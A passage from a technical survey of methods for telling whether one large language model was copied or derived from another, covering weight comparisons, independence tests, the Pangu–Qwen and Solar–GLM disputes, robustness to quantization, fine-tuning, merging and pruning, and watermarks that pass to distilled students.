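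The score in step 5 is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each matrix, CKA builds a table of how similar every row is to every other row, then measures how closely the two tables agree. If the tables are K and L,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. Rotating the rows all at once doesn't change how they relate to one another, just as turning a map doesn't change the distances between cities. CKA therefore ignores rotations and overall scaling, but row 1 of one matrix must correspond to row 1 of the other, which is why the alignment comes first. With limited data, the ordinary estimate is biased, so Zeng and colleagues use a corrected version that stays near zero for unrelated matrices. If the models have different numbers of layers, they solve a second assignment problem to pair the layers.

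They tested AWM on 60 pairs of an original and its descendant, ten for each of six kinds of change:

- fine-tuning on examples
- continued pretraining, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning
- extension to images, video or sound
- pruning
- upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights in several experts.

The test also included 90 pairs of unrelated models. At a threshold that flags 1% of the unrelated pairs, AWM found all 60 descendants and HuRef found 87% of them. The highest score for any unrelated pair was 1.5%, between two generations of OpenLLaMA. Each comparison took under 30 seconds on one gaming GPU.

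Most, but not all, descendants scored far above 1.5%. Zeng and colleagues report each score's distance from the unrelated average, which implies a score of about 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training on 5.5 trillion more tokens. A one-billion-weight model pruned from an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 scored only about 4%. That is still above every unrelated pair, but a developer should hesitate to accuse anyone on such a small margin. The 90 unrelated pairs also came from just 20 models, so they can't show that the false-positive rate is below a few per cent.

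### Comparing spectra

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the list of them is called its spectrum. Reordering or rotating the directions changes the numbers in the matrix but not its spectrum, so spectral methods can compare models without first aligning their units.

GhostSpec, a method by Wang and colleagues, multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix and its value matrix by its output matrix. Doubling one matrix in a pair and halving the other leaves their product unchanged. GhostSpec takes the largest singular values of each product, because earlier research found that fine-tuning mainly affects the small ones. It rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the two models. If the models have different depths, it matches their layers in order, choosing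 the matching with the smallest total difference.

On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean it found every descendant and flagged nothing else. That score uses the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, so results on new models would probably be lower. *SELF* (2025), which uses another spectral method, reports a distance of 21 between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its parent, while ten unrelated models were all more than 40 apart.

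Zhang and colleagues reduce each matrix to a single number. They calculate n eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values, and measure how quickly the larger half of them falls off:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

Here k is half of n, the sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ, and λ₀ is the next largest. A lower α means the largest eigenvalues stand out more from the rest. A model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer has a signature of 224 numbers. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues measure how closely α rises and falls in the same layers for each type of matrix, then average these correlations.

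Comparing signatures of 224 numbers per model matched 126 of 128 derived models to the correct one of eight base models, although the method always had to choose one of the eight. The signature may also help when a host won't release a customer's files, because the host could compute it and send only those numbers. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its weights either.

### Running both models on the same text

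With both weight files, the developer can also run the same texts through both models and compare their hidden states. REEF, a method from 2025, does this using CKA. It can handle models of different widths and isn't affected by reordering. However, at the 1% threshold in Zeng and colleagues' tests, it found only 30% of the descendants and missed all the upcycled, pruned and multimodal ones.

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) look for groups of units that become active together. They use ten texts to extract 64 groups from each of two models, then report the highest correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other. Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored 0.95. But with 4,096 pairs of groups, the highest correlation can be large by chance. The paper also reports strong matches between Qwen models of different sizes, so two models could match because they came from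 the same developer and similar data, even if neither is a copy of the other.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, take the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing to answer. Comparing this direction across models identified the right family for all 76 derived models they tested, and independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. Similarity fell to about 0.5 for two models with their safety training removed, a change developers should expect in a stolen copy. A pruned Llama had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.34 with other descendants of the same model.

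### Independence tests with exact p-values

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random weights a model starts with to calculate a p-value, which none of these scores provides. Before training, the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable, so their numbering is random. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original numbering, while a separately trained model would match it only by chance.

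The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, again by solving an assignment problem, and checks whether the paired units have the same numbers. In a layer of ten units, unrelated models would agree on all ten only once in 3.6 million times. Real layers have thousands of units, so even partial agreement can be overwhelming evidence. Zhu and colleagues measure it with the same rank correlation as the training-order test, which gives a p-value for each layer. They then combine the layers by Fisher's method, which computes

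−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

for L layers and looks up how often chance would produce a total that large.

The p-value is valid regardless of what data the two models were trained on or how the suspect model was made, as long as the developer's training treated all units in a layer alike, as standard methods do. A student model trained only on the answers of the developer's model, starting from its own random weights, counts as independent.

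Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design. The 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Those pairs included Llemma, which comparison by position had scored at only 0.51. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders. Comparing the two models' weights or activations at four points in training gave p-values from 0.12 to 0.82, so the shared data caused no false alarm. In the same situation, a text-based test had wrongly linked two Pythia models.

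This test will probably miss a copy if someone has reordered its units, but it still won't flag an unrelated model as a copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version for models in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. It pairs the two models' units using one set, then again using the other. If one model is a copy of the other, the two pairings should agree whatever order the units are in.

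The second version gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, though nobody has proved that they are exact p-values. The value for a related pair stayed very small when Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of the copy's 32 feed-forward blocks from scratch. This version can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build a three-billion-weight model.

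The tests also support Mistral's statement that it had trained miqu-1-70b from Llama 2. They gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for the leaked model and Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.57 for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. But any other company's fine-tuned Llama 2 would match just as strongly, so the result doesn't show that the leaked weights were Mistral's.

### Separately trained models of the same design

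A good test for comparing models with Llama 2 7B should score the original Llama 7B much lower than the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. In the table, the AWM scores come from Zeng and colleagues, the p-values from Zhu and colleagues, and the other scores from Zhang and colleagues. The fine-tuned models vary between the three studies.

| Method | Llama 7B, trained separately | Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B |
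|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.01 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.92 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GhostSpec | 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| REEF | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.99 |
| Independence test (p-value) | 0.60 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

GhostSpec gave the separately trained model a higher score than three of the six descendants. Wang and colleagues may have missed this problem because the unrelated models in their first experiment had different architectures. The spectral signatures did better, but versions of Llama 2 with 30% or 50% of their weights pruned scored 0.89, lower than the unrelated Llama.

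REEF's low score for the separately trained model is unreliable. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, REEF scored the same pair at 0.94, and every pair among four separately trained models with the Llama design scored between 0.93 and 0.95. The two teams may have used different texts or layers.

Spectral signatures describe how a summary of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. Two models with the same design and similar training can develop similar patterns even if neither was derived from the other. AWM and the independence tests are more specific because they match individual dimensions or units, whose numbering depends on the random starting weights.

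### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented the model as its own, trained on 13 trillion tokens. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices per layer, then correlated the two models' layer-by-layer patterns. The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927.

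Most other pairs among the 12 models Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Their method also closely matched Qwen1.5-MoE to the smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it. They think Huawei used upcycling too. They also found similar patterns in the feed-forward matrices.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation and said it had developed and trained the model independently. No independent audit appears to have settled the dispute.

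An average correlation of 0.927 is a real resemblance but not proof of copying. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9 in the same study, which is only slightly lower. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same method found 75% of descendants at the 1% threshold, and related pairs averaged only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated pairs.

Zhang and colleagues later measured Pangu's similarity to Qwen2.5-14B at 0.91, compared with 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 for Llama 2 13B, and they describe Pangu as derived from Qwen. This adds some support, but their method also compares patterns across layers, and it gave the separately trained Llama models a similarity of 0.92. AWM or the second independence test would be better evidence, and anyone could run them because the weights of both models are public.

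### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

The dispute over Solar Open 100B ended within days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that his competitor Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a government-funded project to develop Korean models. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which are short lists of weights that rescale the numbers passing between layers. KoreaTechDesk reports that this was cosine similarity.

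Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that he showed training logs and checkpoints, said Upstage had trained the model from scratch, and called the LayerNorm match a statistical illusion. He also said a model still counts as trained from scratch if its developer borrows ideas about architecture or the style of inference code but doesn't reuse another model's weights. After the briefing, Ko apologised for causing "unnecessary confusion and controversy", in Digital Today's translation. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, describes the outcome as a public apology and technical verification.

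Such a match can arise without copying. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1, and most stay positive. If two unrelated lists of these weights both have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity will be about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 0.969, because the numbers in both lists are close to 1. Their ordinary correlation would be about zero, because it subtracts each list's average first.

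The accuser's GitHub page, *solar vs glm*, reports that this correlation is about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, but 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. It concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't establish whether one model came from another.

### The controls a sound comparison needs

The developer should first run its test on unrelated models that share its model's design, including the number of layers, and, if possible, have similar training data and methods. If those models also score 0.92, a suspect model's score of 0.92 is very little evidence of copying. Outsiders may have no model with a closed developer's exact design, but the developer can use its own earlier training runs if they started from new random weights. It can also train pairs of small models, as Zhu and colleagues did with OLMo.

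A few such models can expose a bad test, but ranking a suspect against 20 of them can't give a p-value below 1 in 21, or about 0.05. For stronger evidence, the developer needs many more controls or a test whose p-value doesn't depend on them.

The developer also needs to run the test on known descendants of its model, such as quantized, fine-tuned and pruned versions. If the test misses those, its failure to match a suspect model is not evidence that the suspect isn't a copy or descendant.

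The accuser should choose the measure and the parts of the model to compare before looking at the suspect model. A model with 48 layers and seven large matrices in each has 336 matrices. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of a striking match on each one, about three will match by luck, and an accuser who reports only those can make the unrelated model look like a copy.

A developer that built on someone else's open-weight model should include other companies' versions of that model among its controls. It could subtract the shared original from its own weights and the suspect's, then test whether the differences match. A watermark it added to the weights, or a training-order test on its own stage of training, would also link the match to its own work.

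A match between two models doesn't show which came first. To establish this, the developer needs dated checkpoints and training logs, like those Upstage used in its defence.

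## What quantization, fine-tuning and merging do to the evidence

By the time a developer finds a copy of its model, someone has usually changed it. The leaked miqu-1-70b, for example, went through quantization, fine-tuning and merging. Every way of recognising a copy depends on some feature that such changes don't alter.

### How each change acts on a model

Quantization moves almost every weight slightly. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values. Suppose these run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, and four of the weights are 0.031, −0.012, 0.074 and −0.058. They round to 0.03, −0.01, 0.07 and −0.06, which the file stores as the whole numbers 3, −1, 7 and −6, together with the step size. No weight moves more than half a step, and the cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights is 0.999.

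Quantization changes some answers and leaves others the same. If all four weights multiply an input of 1, their total falls from 0.035 to 0.030, an error of 14%. A real unit adds up thousands of products, so most of the errors cancel, but what remains passes from layer to layer and slightly shifts the final token scores. If "Canberra" leads the second-ranked word by 4.6, it stays first, but two words whose scores differ by 0.02 may change places, and the rest of the answer can then change too. At 8 bits there are 256 possible values and the steps are about one-sixteenth as large, so words change places much less often.

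Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the new examples more likely. A short run can change the model's answers a great deal while hardly changing the weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B, position by position, with six models that other teams had trained from it. The similarity was at least 0.998 for the three models with up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training. It was 0.93 after 13 billion tokens and 0.53 after 500 billion.

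Merging usually works only between models that share a starting point. Call the shared weights W₀, and suppose that fine-tuning added A to one copy and B to another. Their average is

W₀ + (A + B) / 2

so the starting point survives in full and each copy's later changes are halved. If a weight was 0.40 in the original, 0.44 in one copy and 0.38 in the other, the merged value is 0.41.

The effect of merging on the developer's evidence therefore depends on whether that evidence is in W₀. If a thief merges two fine-tuned versions of a stolen model, any mark the developer planted is part of W₀ and stays whole. If the developer built on an open-weight model, the thief could merge the stolen version with another company's version of the same model, which would halve everything the developer had added, including the mark. This is less of a risk for a developer that trained its model from scratch,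 because a thief would have little to merge it with except other versions of the same model.

Ordinary pruning sets some weights to zero but leaves the others in place. Structured pruning removes whole units or layers, so the matrices shrink and the remaining weights no longer line up with the original's.

System prompts and retrieval change only what the model reads and leave its weights unchanged. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question.

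This suggests that evidence in the weights should survive nearly everything except very long retraining and structured pruning. Evidence in the text should weaken most under fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model's answers, and less under quantization, which mainly changes answers where the model was almost undecided. Planted answers should survive quantization well because the model was trained to give them a high probability, but later training can overwrite them.

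### How LeafBench compares the methods

Most researchers test their own method on their own choice of models, which makes the results hard to compare. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeafBench to put different methods through the same test, and ZeroPrint's developers later used it. LeafBench's 149 models all come from seven Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights.

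Only 65 of the benchmark's 149 entries are separate weight files, all from public sites. They are 13 originals (six raw pretrained models and seven trained to follow instructions), 18 fine-tuned models, nine more fine-tuned through small add-on matrices, nine quantized models, nine merged ones and seven that the benchmark classes as distilled. The other 84 are the seven instruction-trained models again, running with different system prompts or sampling settings, with retrieval, or with simple interference in their inputs or outputs. The benchmark's 13 kinds of modification count the two kinds of unmodified original but don't include pruning.

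Shao and colleagues treated each of the 13 originals in turn as the developer's model and compared it with all 149 versions, giving 1,937 pairs. They ran eight methods on these pairs, four with access to weights and four with access to text. The main score is again the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

With access to the weights, HuRef had an AUC of 0.994 and Yoon and colleagues' comparison of standard deviations had an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold that flags 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef detected 94% of the descendants and the standard-deviation comparison detected 99%. Nearly all of their errors involved TinyLlama, the smallest model. REEF, which compares hidden states, had an AUC of 0.90, and a method that compares gradients (the changes that further training would make to the weights) had an AUC of 0.80.

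The four text methods had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.71 and found only 23% to 36% of the descendants at the 1% threshold. TRAP had the best AUC. This 2024 method searches for strings of tokens that make the original model answer with a chosen number. The other three were LLMmap, Model Equality Testing and a simple baseline that averages numerical summaries of a model's answers.

### What the scores show about each change

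The two methods that read the weights, HuRef and the one by Yoon and colleagues, scored at least 0.98 on every kind of modified model, as expected. REEF did worse than its access to the weights would suggest, scoring 0.99 on the originals but only 0.84 on fine-tuned models and 0.85 on quantized ones. The last two scores are close even though quantization should have changed the hidden states much less than fine-tuning.

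TRAP's results also follow the prediction, with an AUC of 0.74 on quantized models, 0.67 on merged ones and 0.62 on fully fine-tuned ones. The other text methods scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on all three, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Their failure on quantized models is surprising, since Cai and colleagues' classifiers could hardly tell 8-bit models from the originals. At least five of LeafBench's nine quantized models use 4 bits, which may partly explain the failure. Nine models are also too few for a firm conclusion.

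System prompts and retrieval did little damage by comparison. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.73 on untouched instruction-trained models, 0.72 when a system prompt told them to play a role, and 0.70 with retrieval. These results are compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that such settings alone almost always made the test detect a difference. A new system prompt changes a model's answers, so the model fails a test for exact equality, but its answers can still be closer to the original's than an unrelated model's are.

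Even 0.73 is low for recognising an untouched model. One reason is that the benchmark also counts an instruction-trained model as a descendant of its raw pretrained version, though their outputs are very different. For Model Equality Testing, the published AUCs for each original model average 0.78 when the original was instruction-trained and 0.54 when it was raw. For TRAP, the averages are 0.84 and 0.59.

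Shao and colleagues think raw models are harder to recognise because their answers vary more. The make-up of the benchmark probably contributes too. Each original has about 21 versions, and 12 of them are the instruction-trained model with only its settings changed. The text methods are therefore doing best on copies whose weights are intact. A developer should compare a suspect with the version of its model closest to the one it thinks has escaped, or with several versions if it doesn't know which is closest.

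LeafBench is also an easier test for the weight methods than a real dispute would be. Those same 84 versions have unmodified weights, so recognising them from their files is trivial. The seven families don't include a pair like Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, the kind for which comparisons of patterns across layers gave wrong results. Yoon and colleagues' method also did much worse in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

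### The methods side by side

The table combines results from LeafBench with researchers' tests of individual methods. "No good test" means nobody appears to have measured the effect properly, or the only published figure is an average over several changes. The table leaves out distilled models because many of those in LeafBench are really fine-tuned versions that keep the original's weights.

| Evidence | Access | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Merging | Pruning | System prompt or retrieval |
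|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted prompts and answers | Text | Survives at 8 bits | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the settings | Weakened, sometimes lost | Depends on the scheme |
| Watermark in the model's text | Text | Survives | Weakened | No good test | Survives | Survives prompts; no good test with retrieval |
| Similarity of ordinary answers | Text | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | No good test | Little further loss |
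| Prompts built from the original's weights | Text | Mostly survives | Mixed results | Weakened | No good test | Little further loss |
| Order of the training data | Probabilities or weights | No good test | Mostly survives | Few tests | No good test | No good test on a chat service |
| Watermark read from the weights | Weights | Survives | Survives | No good test | Survives | No effect |
| Comparison of weights | Weights | Mostly survives | Survives with the best methods | Survives | Survives with the best methods | No effect |
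| Comparison of hidden states | Weights | Weakened | Weakened | Slightly weakened | Often lost | No effect |

Planted prompts vary so much because the schemes train the model differently. Chen and colleagues report that most of their models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations, while some older schemes lost theirs. There is little evidence on merging. *Echoes of ownership* (2026) planted fingerprints in models that read images as well as text, and found that the fingerprints' survival depended on both how the copy was fine-tuned and how it was then merged. Pruning 10% to 30% of the weights also reduced the number of correct answers.

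Structured pruning shows how much a comparison of weights depends on aligning the two models. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with versions that other researchers had pruned to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Comparing the weights position by position gave similarities of 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as for unrelated models, while HuRef gave 0.29 to 0.57. AWM, which aligns the models first, identified every pruned model in its own tests, though sometimes by a narrow margin.

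Tang and colleagues report HuRef scores above 0.97 for two quantized models but an unexplained 0.007 for a quantized OLMo 2. Rounding is very unlikely to have erased the resemblance between the weights, so the cause may be how HuRef read or processed the quantized file. A developer can guard against such a failure by multiplying the stored whole numbers by their step sizes before comparing weights, and by checking that its test recognises a quantized copy the developer has made. AWM's published tests did not include quantized or merged models.

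### When a match survives too easily

Comparing hidden states can falsely match unrelated models, even though it can look better than any other evidence on fine-tuned ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests, REEF, which compares hidden states, still gave a score of 0.998 after 700 billion tokens of further training. But it also gave unrelated models an average score of 0.73, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 it flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related. AttnDiff, which compares changes in attention between paired prompts, flagged 71% of them.

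Part of the problem is that REEF uses CKA without AWM's correction for limited data. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each the size of the 8,192-dimensional hidden states for 200 texts. Ordinary CKA gave a similarity of 0.976, and the corrected form gave 0.001.

Even with the corrected CKA formula, unrelated models look similar, because training makes their hidden states more alike. Seven unrelated pretrained models had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. When Tang and colleagues kept the models' architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. A developer that tested only whether a match survived fine-tuning would rate REEF very highly, but would then flag almost any unrelated model as a copy.

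Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, looks at how much each layer changes the hidden state. If h is the state before a layer and h′ the state after it, the main measurement is

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars mean the length of the list of numbers, treated as an arrow. A layer that moves a state of length 50 by 10 has a ρ of 0.2. TrFP records this for 200 texts at every layer, along with how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far the state has moved from where it began. Reordering a model's units doesn't alter any of these lengths. With the threshold at 0.5, the method recognised all 98 related pairs and none of the 672 unrelated ones.

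TrFP also gave the model with 700 billion tokens of extra training a similarity of 0.9995 to Llama 2. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.887 for the related pairs in the main test, many of which involved much smaller changes. One pruned and fine-tuned model scored 0.9996, although the pruned model it came from scored only 0.91. Another group should repeat these measurements before anyone relies on them in an accusation.

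### From small test models to a frontier model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, even in newer papers. *AttnDiff* (2026) covers models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The main comparisons in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) start from models with 7 or 8 billion.

The fine-tuning is usually light as well. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a fingerprint after one to three passes through instruction and conversation datasets, or after training on 38,400 mathematics examples. This reasonably approximates a small company adapting a model to its own business, but it provides little evidence about whether the fingerprint would survive months of continued training by a well-funded group.

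Researchers tend to test one change at a time. *From Bits to Beliefs*, for example, varies the marked model's share of a merge from 10% to 90%, and tests pruning and quantization separately. A copy in circulation may go through several changes in a row, as miqu-1-70b did, and a mark that survives each change alone could still fail after all of them.

In the heaviest retraining in any of these tests, Alibaba used 5.5 trillion tokens to turn Qwen2.5-7B into a programming model. Zeng and colleagues still recognised the model with AWM. Older methods can fail after much less retraining. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, HuRef's score for descendants of Llama 2 fell to 0.46 after 13 billion tokens and to 0.02 after 500 billion.

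A low score can still be evidence. HuRef still ranked the two Alibaba Qwen programming models in LeafBench above the unrelated ones. Unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' tests averaged 0.003, so even 0.02 may stand out. But a score that low leaves very little margin for error, and a developer would want a second test before acting on it.

Few thieves could retrain a frontier model as heavily as Alibaba retrained its small one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The same amount of compute would therefore train a trillion-weight model on only about 39 billion tokens if it uses every weight for every token, or on more if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A state that stole a model could afford a longer run, and no published test shows how much of the evidence would remain in a model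 of that size.

The gap is widest when investigators can see only the suspect model's text. AWM's result with 5.5 trillion tokens and the strongest results for the training-order test both require the suspect's weights. Tests of planted prompts and text watermarks mostly involve a few training passes through a modest dataset. Nobody appears to have tested a text-based method on a frontier model after someone else had retrained it at length.

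Developers can try out their identification tests on their own releases. They often build several releases from one pretrained model, with a great deal of further training in between, so each later release is a heavily retrained descendant of known origin. The developer can quantize a later release, add a system prompt and check which tests still connect it with the earlier version.

### An operator who wants to hide the copy

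People make the changes discussed so far for ordinary reasons. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that ten published text-access schemes largely or wholly failed against an operator trying to evade detection.

Later results are somewhat better, though the tests are small. Shao and colleagues report that ZeroPrint's match survived two simple countermeasures on two models, but ZeroPrint misses most descendants even when nobody is hiding them. Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on two models against an operator who knew how the method worked but not which texts the developer would use. The score stayed above the threshold throughout, and the stronger attempts to lower it made the models noticeably worse. Tang and colleagues leave tests against more determined opponents to future work. TrFP also needs the suspect model's weights, which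 an operator hiding a copy has no reason to hand over.

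## What distillation does to the evidence

Quantization, fine-tuning and merging keep many of the original model's weights, though slightly altered. Distillation copies none of them, so a sound comparison of weights should find no link between student and teacher, however well the student imitates the teacher. Any trace must come through the teacher's text, such as a formatting habit, a wrong date the teacher always gives, or a watermark in its word choice.

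If someone removes layers from a stolen model and trains the rest on the full model's answers, the smaller model is still a copy rather than a student in this sense, because its weights began as the developer's. Investigators may still be able to find the remaining layers by aligning the two models before comparing them.

### Customers and thieves

When a customer distils a model through the official service, the developer has the account details and request times, and may have kept the answers. If the developer's serving software adds a watermark, the text used to train the student model will contain it.

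A thief who distils a stolen model runs it privately, so the developer has no logs and the thief can generate as many answers as the hardware allows. The thief's software won't add the official service's watermark, so only a mark that the developer trained into the weights can reach the student model.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a test of this second case. The researchers gave a watermarked mixture-of-experts model 40,000 short passages from web pages, had it write 512 tokens after each, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. The watermark transferred even though the student had no experts. The student's perplexity was 18.5% and 21.0% worse than the teacher's in the two settings tested. The detector also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so a developer should include such students when setting its threshold.

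If the developer has never released a model, no ordinary customer could have distilled it. Finding a model distilled from it would suggest that its weights, or a large collection of its answers, had left the developer's control.

### How a watermark passes to a student

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if training a student model on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the student. With a red-green watermark, the student learns a slight bias towards green tokens, but only for sequences like those it saw in training, because the green list changes with the preceding tokens.

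The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total, with a red-green watermark. They then fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% watermarked text. Meta had trained the two models on different data, which reduced the risk of mistaking the effects of a shared origin for a transferred watermark.

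If the developer has the student's weights, it can run the student on marked text and check whether the predicted next token is green at each position. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens this way, enough to detect a very slight bias toward green tokens. If the developer can see only the student's text, it prompts the student and measures how often the tokens in its answers are green, counting only tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's marked text.

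The table shows how much of the fine-tuning data had to carry the mark, and the p-value this gave.

| Access to the student | Developer has the marked training text | Developer has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked: below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked: below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text | 1% marked: below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% marked: below 10⁻⁵ |

The text tests scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 15,000 answers of 100 tokens each.

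A developer who prompts an innocent model with marked text can get a false alarm, because the model may repeat phrases from the prompt, and those phrases contain more green tokens than chance would produce. Without a correction, models that had never trained on marked text had average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. Sander and colleagues therefore ignore any sequence that already appears in the prompt and count each remaining sequence only once. With both rules, the p-values for innocent models averaged close to 0.5, as expected.

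### How long the trace lasts

The trace weakens sharply as more preceding tokens determine the green list. When all the training text was watermarked, a test of 30,000 tokens from the student gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn each one.

Further training also weakens the trace. After a second fine-tuning on human-written conversations, the p-value for a student whose training data was 10% marked rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported that students could learn to write watermarked text but lost the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. The two results are compatible because a bias too weak to show in a single answer can still be detected across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

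Developers may not have to accept worse answers in exchange for a radioactive mark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested three watermarks that work by keyed sampling, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. The simplest of the three, Gumbel-max, uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the highest value of

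R^(1/p)

where p is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose "long" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "slow" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the software picks "slow". Averaged over random keys, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability requires, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, and the developer can detect that.

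The researchers distilled a 14-billion-weight reasoning model into a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, using about 2,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems for each watermark. All three watermarks transferred to the student model, and the p-value for TextSeal, the paper's own method, was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The student learned mathematics about as well from marked solutions as from unmarked ones. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had the student's weights and fed it the exact solutions it had trained on. The result doesn't show that Google could find the SynthID mark in a rival's model through an endpoint.

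Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) report in *Asking Back* that rewriting the teacher's answers before training can remove such marks while preserving what the student learns. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), rewriting also weakens that paper's audit, as do continued fine-tuning and test questions outside the subject of the distillation.

Yang and colleagues tried marking the teacher's behaviour instead. They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama to end its answers with a follow-up question, and it did so about 91% of the time. They then trained small student models from three other families on those answers. Gemma showed the behaviour at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, OLMo at 80.9% and Qwen at 45.2%.

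A behavioural mark is weaker evidence because unrelated models may behave the same way. In a separate test with two Qwen models, a student trained on ordinary answers ended 5% of its answers with a question mark, and many commercial assistants are trained to ask follow-up questions. The developer would have to measure how often many unrelated models show the behaviour, which isn't necessary with a keyed watermark.

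### Antidistillation fingerprinting

An ordinary red-green watermark boosts every green token equally, including poor choices that a student is unlikely to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small proxy model to decide which tokens to boost. It stands in for the student, whose design the developer doesn't know. For each new token, the serving software takes these steps:

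1. It uses the secret key and the two preceding tokens to assign half the vocabulary to the green list.
2. It runs the proxy on the text so far to get a probability, q, for every possible next token.
3. It adds up the proxy's probabilities for all the green tokens to get a total, L.
4. It gives each token a score of q × (1 − L) if the token is green, or −q × L if it is red.
5. It multiplies these scores by a chosen strength, λ, adds them to the teacher's own token scores and samples the next token.

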